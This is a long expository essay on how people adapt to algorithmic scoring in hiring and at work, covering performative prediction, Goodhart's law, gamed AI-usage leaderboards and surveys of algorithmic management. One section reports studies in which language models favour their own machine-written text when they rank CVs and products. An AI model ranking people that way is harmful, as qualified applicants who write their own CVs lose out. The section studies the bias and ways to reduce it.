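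The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group has the same scores but must spend 4 per unit to raise them, perhaps because its members have less money or know fewer people who understand the system. They can raise their scores by only 0.25. With the bar at 1.5, qualified members who score between 1.0 and 1.25 stay out, and the group's social burden is 0.5, twice that of the first group. The gap between the two groups' burdens widens each time the institution raises the bar.

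Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender who requires a higher score to guard against gaming adds more to the burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones. The scores and repayments are real, but Milli and colleagues made an assumption about how hard it is to raise a score by a point, so the exercise shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

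Effort spent on raising a score often does some good, unlike in this example, where all of it is wasted. An applicant who raises her score by learning to do the job benefits, and so does her employer. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, covers improvement as well as gaming. A good rule rewards changes that make people better qualified, but an institution can design one only if it knows which features cause success and which merely accompany it.

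### Predictions that shape their own data

Most institutions periodically retrain their models on newer records, and by then people have adapted to the old model. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) created a general framework for such loops in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when it influences what it predicts. For instance, when a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers go there and fill it.

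In this framework, D(θ) is the data that people produce once model θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ*), the data that its own use brings about.

Suppose that software screens CVs by comparing the number of skills on each with n, the average for good applicants in its training data. Good applicants used to list 6 skills on average, but once they learn what the software measures, they list 6 + n/2 to be safe. The vendor first trains the software on old CVs, so n is 6 and applicants start to list 9. After retraining, n is 9 and they list 10.5, then 11.25, and so on towards 12. At 12, n matches the new CVs, so further retraining changes nothing. Applicants then list twice as many skills as they used to, without having learned any new ones.

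Retraining settles here because each extra skill in the prediction adds only half a skill to the next batch of CVs. If it added two, the lists would grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the error measure is suitably smooth and curved and people's response to the model is weak enough.

A stable model need not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. A different model might lead people to behave differently and have fewer errors as a result, but an employer who checks the software against last year's applications could not tell. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish two ways to reduce error: learning, which fits the model better to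 people as they are, and steering, which changes people so that they become easier to predict. The German foresters did both, first learning by measuring the old forest and then steering by planting the new one.

More recent theory gives some grounds for optimism. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what a model predicts, such as a product's real quality, does not depend on the model. He proves that retraining, with a suitable mathematical restraint on the model, then converges towards this part, however small it is and however strongly the model influences the rest. If that holds in hiring, repeated retraining would eventually pick out something real about applicants. But the theorem does not cover how much time people spend on their CVs in the meantime.

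### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants. They found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI assessor than to a human one, apparently because they believe AI values analysis more.

Goergen and colleagues asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college, telling some that an AI would assess how they approached a task and the rest that a person would. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical, averaging 6.00 on a seven-point scale, against 5.59 for those who expected a person. Another study added a group who described themselves without being assessed. They averaged 5.42, against 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. Both kinds of assessment led people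 to describe themselves as more analytical, but the increase was more than twice as large with AI.

These are answers on questionnaires, which are easy to adjust. A third study added an incentive by offering places in a research pool to people who did well. The 1,789 participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 if someone favours neither kind, and to less if she favours the analytical ones. The median was 18 under human assessment and 16 under AI assessment, a real but modest shift of about two places in the whole ranking.

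The shift depends on what people believe about AI. It disappeared when Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and it reversed when the researchers asked them why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Telling people that an AI would do the early assessment but a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but did not remove it.

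Outside the laboratory the evidence is weaker. Freelancers who applied for a real event-planning job on Upwork described themselves as slightly more analytical when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor, but the platform didn't allow fully random assignment. Equalture, a company that sells game-based hiring tests, surveyed 1,421 applicants. The more they suspected that an algorithm had assessed them, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12.

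Most of these changes take applicants no extra time, since choosing "analytical" is as quick as choosing "intuitive", but they can affect who gets the job. In the study with the unassessed group, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6 on the analytical scale. Under that rule, 27 per cent of participants would have got the job only when an AI assessed them. No real employer used this cut-off, but one with a similar rule could end up hiring intuitive people who had pretended to be analytical.

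Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require some employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring. Disclosure alone leads applicants to guess at the criteria. Publishing the criteria would end the guessing but would also give unqualified applicants the information they have in the strategic model. Employers can partly avoid this dilemma by publishing criteria that people can meet only by being good at the job.

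### Models that favour machine-written text

Applicants who guess at an AI's taste in people may be wrong about it. Its taste in prose is easier to measure. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of texts about the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product, paper or film they would recommend. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plots, and showed each pair in both orders. Human raters chose between the same kinds of texts without knowing who had written which. These were the results when the model GPT-4 wrote the machine versions:

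| Kind of text | People chose the machine's version | Models chose the machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts of papers | 61% | 78% |
| Film plots | 58% | 70% |

The human column matters because models might favour machine-written text simply for being clearer. That could explain part of the result for papers and films, where people favoured it too. It cannot explain the result for products, where people chose the machine-written text only about a third of the time. A seller who wants AI shopping assistants to recommend her kettle would still do well to use the machine-written style.

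Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human raters, about six for each kind of text, and they call this human baseline preliminary. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first, which may have hidden part of the effect. The difference for films vanished when the text was by GPT-3.5, an older model. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the price people would have to pay for access to a good model to avoid being passed over.

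There is a market among web publishers for advice on writing for AI readers. In *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, Search Engine Journal told its readers, who make a living from being found online, that AI-assisted text might have an advantage as more recommendations pass through AI. The same page promotes a programme called "Be the AI-Cited Source", on content structure and schema (labels that tell software what each part of a web page contains). This is weak evidence of how many publishers have changed their pages, or of whether those changes have left human readers worse off. Clear headings and accurate labels could well help both people and AI systems.

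In hiring, the applicant and the employer may use the same model. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common, had several models rewrite them, and asked the models to compare the versions. Most models favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. The estimated bias ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across the major models. The models did not consistently prefer their own text to another model's.

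Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. The disadvantage was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting. Of these experiments, this simulation is the clearest case of harm with no benefit, because candidates who do not adapt lose interviews and the employer gains nothing from those who do. The extent of the harm in practice depends on how many employers let a model rank CVs without a recruiter checking the results.

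The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. Telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that showed less of the bias, cut the preference for machine-written CVs by 17 to 63 per cent. An employer could do either right away, whereas applicants can only buy access to the right model, if they can find out which one it is.

Some help with writing harms no one. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic assistance improved the writing in CVs and led to more hiring. If an applicant's poor spelling had hidden her ability from employers, a tool that corrects her spelling helps them see it.

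### When an AI conducts the interview

The best evidence that people can gain from dealing with a machine comes from a recruitment firm in the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI introduced itself as an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants in all three groups also took a standardised test, and they knew that a human recruiter would review their interview and decide whether to make an offer.

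In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received an offer, against 8.70 per cent in the human group, a 12 per cent increase. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel's revised version (2026) adds that the people hired were no less productive.

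When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. On average, they scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a person. They may have expected a machine to be more patient or less prejudiced. Convenience may explain their choice just as much, since they could book an AI interview sooner, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Among applicants who answered a survey about their interview, 3.30 per cent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent of those interviewed by a person.

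The AI-led interviews also had drawbacks. Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical trouble in 7 per cent of interviews. Applicants found the conversation less natural. They also asked fewer questions of their own, which matters because applicants use interviews to judge the job, though the higher retention suggests that they weren't badly misled about the work. According to eWeek, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one they had led themselves.

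Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to better information. Human recruiters vary, and on a busy day one may skip a topic or cut an answer short. The AI covered more topics, asked about them more consistently, and could still follow up on what an applicant had just said. In Scott's terms, it made applicants more legible, but by asking more questions and letting them answer in their own words. If Goergen and colleagues are right about the effect of a human final say, applicants also had less reason to tailor their answers to a machine, because a person made the decision.

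It is uncertain how widely the result applies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applications but only one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist. Applicants may react differently if the job is senior or if the interviewer also makes the hiring decision. Some employers already leave out the conversation. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit answers to an online platform and AI often assesses them.

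### Whether free text removes the need to adapt

Older hiring software searched CVs for keywords, so an applicant who wrote "looked after the accounts" could lose out to one who wrote "bookkeeping". A language model can recognise that the two mean much the same, as it can read the tenant's range of incomes. Better models should remove most of the adjustments people made to force true answers into bad fields, provided that institutions replace those fields.

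In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the larger models had an especially strong bias towards their own writing, so greater ability did not by itself remove the effect of style. Those models, and the ones Laurito and colleagues used, are now well behind the best available. Someone should repeat both experiments with current models and many more human raters. Until then, an employer can test for this bias by submitting the same CVs in an applicant's words and in a model's to see whether the ranking changes.

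Language models also make it much easier to adapt, but in the strategic model this can leave qualified applicants worse off on average. In the earlier example, the institution's fair threshold was 1.0. If a writing assistant cuts the cost of raising a score from 2 per unit to 0.2, an unqualified applicant can close a gap of almost 5 units, so the institution would have to raise its bar to 6.0 to keep all of them out. Qualified applicants with scores between 1.0 and 2.0 would then each bear a cost of between 0.8 and 1.0, and the social burden would rise from 0.25 to 0.9.

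An employer who can no longer learn much from a well-written CV will look for something harder for applicants to give, such as their time. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, researchers advertised four positions and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Only 1,108 completed it. The researchers suggest that finishing the interview may itself reveal a stronger preference for the job, but it may also depend on having a free half-hour and a quiet room. At the stated length, those who finished gave between about 550 and 740 hours in total, and an employer that uses AI interviewers can ask for those hours without using a recruiter's time to conduct the interviews.

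## What happens when a score replaces the goal?

Job applicants have to satisfy a scoring system a few times in a job search, but once hired, they may have to satisfy one every working day. Suppose again that the rent applicant's council rates its caseworkers by the share of claims that go through without an error message.

That share is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The council wants tenants to keep their homes, but finding out whether they did would take months, and landlords affect the result as much as caseworkers do. The error rate is available every Friday. It was probably a fair guide before anyone's appraisal depended on it, because caseworkers who took the trouble to ring tenants also made fewer errors. Now a caseworker can improve her rate by ringing more tenants, but also by typing in whatever figure the form accepts or leaving the shift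 workers' claims for a colleague.

Goodhart's law describes this problem. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. It is a rule of thumb that applies to the extent that people can improve the measure without getting closer to the goal. A runner who wants to be faster, for example, can safely aim for a better marathon time, because she can hardly improve her time without running faster.

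### A worker with two tasks

A target can do harm even if nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing, much as Winner's testing official feared. Both sides could be right, because paying for one task affects both how hard people work and which tasks they choose.

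Suppose a caseworker divides her effort between closing claims (e1), which the software counts, and finding out what tenants need (e2), which nobody counts. The numbers here are invented. Her effort costs her

½(e1² + e2²) + 0.5·e1·e2.

The squared terms mean each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The final term means the more she does of one task, the more tiring the other becomes. The council pays her b for each unit of e1 and nothing for e2. But she cares about tenants, so each unit of e2 is worth 1 to her anyway.

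She adds effort to each task until the burden of another unit equals what she gains from it. That gives two equations, b = e1 + 0.5·e2 and 1 = e2 + 0.5·e1. For b between 0.5 and 2, the solution is e1 = (b − 0.5)/0.75 and e2 = (1 − 0.5b)/0.75.

The last column of the table shows the value of the caseworker's effort to the council, plus her own satisfaction, minus the burden of the effort on her. Each unit of either kind of effort is assumed to be worth 2 to the council. Her pay cancels out because she gains what the council pays.

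| Pay per unit of measured effort (b) | Measured effort (e1) | Unmeasured effort (e2) | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.24 |

A moderate bonus works better than no bonus, but a large one is worse than none. With a bonus of 1.8, the caseworker has almost stopped finding out what tenants need, although she still cares about them just as much. The council's managers see only the number of closed claims, so they would consider the large bonus a great success.

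This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the tasks compete for her energy. If they helped each other, for instance because a caseworker who knows a tenant's story closes the claim faster, the final term would be −0.5·e1·e2. Raising the bonus from 1 to 1.8 would then increase her unmeasured effort from 2.00 to 2.53. The second is that the council cannot measure e2; otherwise it could pay for both. The third is that she has an inner motive. Without it, she would put no effort into the unmeasured task at any level of pay, so a bonus would have nothing to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that earlier models left out this loss because they typically assumed people would not work without incentive pay.

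The best bonus also depends on how much the unmeasured work is worth. In this example, ignoring the risk that a noisy measure imposes on the worker, the best bonus is the value of a unit of measured work minus half the value of a unit of unmeasured work, which comes to 1. If a unit of unmeasured work were worth only 0.4 to the council, the best bonus would be 1.8.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus, and give the example of a builder renovating a home. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, and the builder can freely shift attention between them and speed, the owner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. Commercial building contracts often do include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to buyers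 who can specify and check quality.

Strong incentives also suit people who own what they might otherwise neglect. The holder of a fast-food franchise keeps at least 90 per cent of sales but suffers if the restaurant declines. Salaried managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. An employer can also split the tasks between jobs, so one caseworker closes claims for a bonus and another visits tenants for a fixed wage.

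### Targets for using AI

In 2025 and 2026 some employers began to track or reward how much their staff used AI. Many counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced in a memo that AI use would become part of performance reviews (quoted in Willison, 2025). About a year later he said the company had dropped the idea. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees had begun to ask whether Duolingo wanted them to use AI for its own sake. Von Ahn admitted that the company had been pushing something that "in some cases did not fit", instead of holding people accountable for results.

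A Meta employee built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that the employees on it used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost over $1.4 million at list prices. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta says it did not ask for this, but the company had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers.

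*The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, collected accounts from engineers at several companies. Those at Meta said people near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Microsoft also had a dashboard, and one engineer there admitted to inflating the numbers for fear of seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked AI questions the documentation already answered and had it prototype features nobody intended to finish. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed each engineer a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Engineers could look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

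Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked staff by their activity on the company's AI coding platform. Some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The company announced that it had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (The Decoder, *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*). Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", a measure meant to count AI-generated code that proves useful.

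Accounts differ on how much these scores affected people's careers. Amazon says that employees built KiroRank as an unofficial trial and that it does not use AI activity as a performance metric. Yet Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that one employee said they had gamed the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) reports a lawsuit by 26 Meta employees who allege that the company considered token use when it chose whom to lay off, and kept counting while people were on sick or parental leave. If the allegation is true, even a score that looks unofficial can be hard for employees to ignore. The same article gives a second-hand account of Chinese technology firms whose staff pay up to 2,000 yuan a month for their own AI subscriptions to keep up.

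Accounts like these can't show how common gaming is. The best measurements come from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The rule was meant to get people to try the assistant, and many more did so for the first time. But monthly totals clustered at 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

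The company then revised its incentives and halved the target, at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches that had changed with those that had not. The change reduced queries by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the drop. Gong and colleagues could not distinguish the change in useful queries from zero.

The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 per cent. This fits the two-task model, in which a weaker incentive for the counted task frees effort for other work. But the time saved probably can't explain a rise that large on its own. A 30 per cent cut from about 200 queries is 60 queries a month, which at two minutes each would take two hours, little more than 1 per cent of a full-time month. Distraction, resentment or other parts of the revised scheme might explain some of the rise.

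Most of these companies changed course within about a year, much faster than the council in the worked example would fix its form. One reason is that the waste showed up in their own accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta, Uber and AT&T began capping their staff's use of AI.

Shopify, an e-commerce company, seems to have managed a similar measure well. It set up a token leaderboard in 2025, when many engineers had not yet tried the tools, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the system cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. This has caught agents running out of control and revealed faults in the company's infrastructure. The head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also asks the heaviest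 users what they are working on. Gergely's account relies largely on Thawar, but the method is sensible because managers use the number to decide which work to examine.

### Value capture

In the two-task model, the caseworker's concern for tenants stays at 1 no matter how large the bonus gets. If the council abolished the bonus, she would go back to helping them. C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where the concern itself changes because simplified values replace rich ones.

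Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's tour of Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

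In value capture, people or groups adopt a simplified version of their values without adapting it to their own situation, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. This can also happen to people whose values are still developing. People may adopt the simplified version willingly. Many buy a Fitbit, for example, because they hope it will change what motivates them.

Institutions like numbers because a number leaves out whatever a stranger would not understand, so people elsewhere can use it. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, whose examples include the hide, an old English measure of land. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. It measured what mattered to a farmer, but only someone who knew the district could tell how much land it covered. A distant official could administer land measured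 in acres without that knowledge. Similarly, written comments can tell a future nurse and a future lawyer different things about their essays, while a grade average lets an admissions officer sort thousands of applicants in a spreadsheet.

Nguyen gives several reasons why people then let such numbers into their own thinking. People tend to trust information that is easy to process, and everyone is familiar with numbers. A clear target offers some of the pleasure of a game, in which players always know what to do and how well they are doing. Shared numbers also make it easy for people to justify themselves. An academic may struggle to explain why her article matters, but anyone can see that it has 400 citations.

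Capture can happen without changing what people say they value. Nguyen describes an academic who still sincerely says she cares about truth and understanding, but judges each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and plans the next one accordingly. He calls this application capture, and a questionnaire about her values would not detect it.

On this account, someone who games a score has not been captured by it. The Microsoft engineer knew that the extra tokens were useless and produced them to protect a job. People who use a number but still judge for themselves whether it helps have not been captured either. A man might follow his step count for three months, ask himself whether he feels any healthier, and stop using the device if he doesn't.

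Nguyen objects to capture mainly because ready-made values fit badly. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he began to look for elegant climbs and to make them with as much control as he could. He was free to adjust his aim, whereas a Fitbit wearer cannot change how the device counts. He does not think capture is always wrong, because a precise shared target can be worth the loss of nuance when very many people have to cooperate, as in reducing carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates.

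### Do people's values change, or only their behaviour?

*The message hidden within the pattern* (AI and Society, 2026) applies Nguyen's idea to AI. Alignment research usually tries to fit machines to human values, but the paper points out that people could also simplify human values until machines can satisfy them, which it calls the reverse alignment problem. The mechanism is value capture. Designers reduce a value to something a system can measure and maximise, the results feed back into society, and people tacitly adopt the reduced version. This problem is different from reverse alignment, the redesign of institutions that RadicalxChange and Weyl and colleagues recommend.

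The argument is a good warning for anyone who judges a system by whether people are satisfied with it. The council's staff would be happier if the system improved, but they would also be happier if they came to care only about the rate of accepted claims. The council could not tell from a staff survey which had happened.

*The message hidden within the pattern* argues that the simplification is already under way. That claim would need evidence that people keep pursuing a score when it no longer benefits them.

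American law schools provide some of the best evidence so far. Nguyen relies on *Engines of Anxiety*, in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study the law school rankings published by the magazine US News & World Report. Before the rankings, some schools served poor local communities, while others concentrated on research or corporate law. Most later gave up their distinctive missions, because schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants. Nguyen accepts that administrators could have been responding to these incentives without changing their own values. But in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied, most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake, and no longer asked what kind of legal education they wanted.

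Even so, employers also look at the rankings, so a student who talks of nothing else may be thinking about jobs. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a better test because no concrete reward depended on a country's rank. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen also cites, its creators warned loudly when they published it that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became very keen to rise in it. But prestige is also a reward, and a minister may want a better rank to help win the next election.

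The AI-use targets are mostly evidence against this. When the medical-device company halved its target, most of the useless queries disappeared, which suggests that employees had never come to value them. Amazon may be a partial exception. The employee who gamed KiroRank after a bad review called it "the most fun I've had at work", and many people who commented on the announcement of its closure asked for it back. But people can enjoy a contest without thinking that it measures anything important, and nobody seems to have checked whether employees kept wasting tokens after the ranking was gone.

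Managers may have been more at risk of capture than their staff. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Munis notes that Huang did not explain why he chose half the salary. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so commercial interest would explain the remark as well as capture would.

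There is good evidence that scores change behaviour. The evidence that they change values is weaker, and is most convincing for people who are still forming their aims, such as prospective students. Very little of it concerns AI.

### The case for keeping score

A workplace without metrics can still be unfair. A manager can promote friends and claim the decision was a matter of judgement, and a caseworker who handles twice as many difficult claims as her colleagues has no way to prove it. Metrics can also expose neglect, as a count of the applicants' lost hours would have done in the worked example. Fewer applicants reported gender discrimination after the AI interviews in the Philippines, which gives some support to the claim about fairness.

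Even a crude target can help people start something new. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's contest was unhealthy. The rise in first-time use at the medical-device company supports his point. But the benefit comes mostly at the start. Once people know the tool, they can judge when it helps, and a monthly quota overrides that judgement. In a survey by the software company WalkMe, which Munis cites, more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer.

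AI might also reduce the need for crude counts. Porter's trade-off between nuance and portability exists partly because no head office can read 10,000 written evaluations, but a language model can. Nguyen says that present methods of combining information inevitably lose nuance, which leaves room for better methods. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes AI that combines survey comments, chats and data on employees' behaviour. The article also reports psychologists' advice to decide first which outcomes matter. In the two-task model, such a system would let the council measure e2, however roughly, and reward both kinds of work.

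There is some evidence that looking at content helps. Gong and colleagues had to examine the queries themselves to find that 31 per cent were useless, which a count would not have shown. Some employers have also begun to reward results. In April 2026 the marketing software company Omnisend introduced raises of 2 to 4 per cent for outstanding users of AI, based on the time and money they save, the tangible results, and how many colleagues adopt their methods. These criteria are closer to what the company wants than a token count is, but employees who estimate their own time savings have an incentive to overstate them.

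People can still tailor their work to a richer assessment. Employees might learn to write their chats and reports to suit an AI assessor, much as job applicants adjust how they present themselves. They would also find the assessment harder to challenge. A caseworker can explain what is wrong with an error rate more easily than she can dispute a score that software derived from a year of her messages. If the employer ranks people by that single score, the ranking loses most of the assessment's nuance.

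The council could test either kind of score fairly cheaply. It could pick 100 closed claims at random, find out a year later whether the tenants still had their homes, and see whether caseworkers with better scores had better results. It would have to keep the findings out of everyone's appraisal, or caseworkers would have a reason to avoid the tenants most likely to lose their homes.

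## How many workers are managed by software, and how do they fare?

The error rate that the council uses to judge its caseworkers is a small example of algorithmic management. Estimates of how many people work under such systems depend heavily on what researchers count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 90 per cent of American firms had adopted algorithmic management. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found that a computer program determines the working hours of 10 per cent of EU employees. These figures can both be right because the first counts firms that use algorithmic management in some form, while the second counts employees subject to one particular form of it.

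Most of the evidence comes from four large surveys. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of managers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* by Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) analyses AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of a random sample of working-age people. The polling company Ipsos conducted it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews from the European Working Conditions Survey. The newest survey is a Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion poll for the Commission that covered small and medium-sized firms and "mid-caps", the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports its results.

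| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, published February 2025 | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | The firm uses at least one of 15 tools | United States 90%, four European countries 79%, Japan 40% |
| AIM-WORK, October 2024 to January 2025 | 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries | The worker reports a given practice | Hours allocated automatically 24%, tasks 21% |
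| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | Over 36,600 people in 35 countries (the figures are for EU employees) | A program does it to a large or some extent | Performance monitored 19%, tasks allocated 18%, hours set 10% |
| Flash Eurobarometer, published October 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU firms | The firm uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

### How the definition moves the figure

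The OECD's 15 tools include software that allocates work schedules, monitors the tone of employees' calls, checks for fatigue or penalises poor performance. Tools that only collect data about workers also count. The 79 per cent in Europe therefore includes firms that only record employees' hours electronically as well as firms that rank and penalise staff automatically. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* attributes the high rates to this broad definition. However, more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the tools, so firms with only one or two simple tools do not explain the high American figure.

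Estimates also depend on whether researchers count firms or people. Suppose ten companies each employ 100 people, including ten drivers, and use tracking software only for the drivers. A survey of managers would find that every company used algorithmic management, while a survey of workers would find that software managed one in ten.

Even within a single survey, the share of workers managed by software depends on which practices are counted. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sort the practices in AIM-WORK into four kinds. Physical monitoring tracks where people are, for instance with cameras or vehicle trackers, and activity monitoring tracks what they do on computers and phones. Algorithmic direction covers automated hours, tasks, instructions and pace. Algorithmic evaluation covers leaderboards, points, customer ratings and the cancellation of shifts when a worker's rating drops. About 71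 per cent of workers use digital tools and report at least one of the four kinds, but only 2 per cent report all four. The researchers left out electronic timekeeping, which covers the hours of 37 per cent of workers, because it is so common that it reveals little about the rest of a job. Including it would raise the 71 per cent figure.

Small differences in wording matter too. The AIM-WORK and Eurofound figures are fairly close for tasks (21 and 18 per cent) but not for working hours (24 and 10 per cent). The AIM-WORK interviewers asked whether a digital device automatically allocates people's rosters or shifts to them. A waiter might say yes if his manager draws up the rota and an app sends it to his phone, but he would be less likely to say that a program determines his hours. This probably explains part of the gap.

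The practices most like those of a demanding boss are much rarer. In AIM-WORK, 13 per cent of workers receive automatic points or prizes, 12 per cent appear on an automatic ranking and 10 per cent follow automated instructions. Software can cancel the shifts of 7 per cent if their ratings fall too low, and it sets the pace of work for 5 per cent.

The Eurobarometer's 42 per cent covers even more than the OECD's definition, since a firm can qualify by using AI to answer customers. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, among firms that use such tools, 47 per cent use them for customer service, the most common use, 36 per cent for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30 per cent for planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness gives the monitoring figure as a share of all the firms interviewed, but the Brussels Times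 must be correct, because 47 per cent of all firms can't use AI for customer service if only 42 per cent use it at all. About 15 per cent of the firms surveyed therefore use these systems to monitor performance, and about 13 per cent to plan and schedule work.

The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) open *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* by observing that nearly half of EU employers distrust AI for staffing decisions, yet 42 per cent already use AI. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because many of the 42 per cent don't use AI for staffing decisions, and the firms that distrust it may largely be the ones that haven't adopted it.

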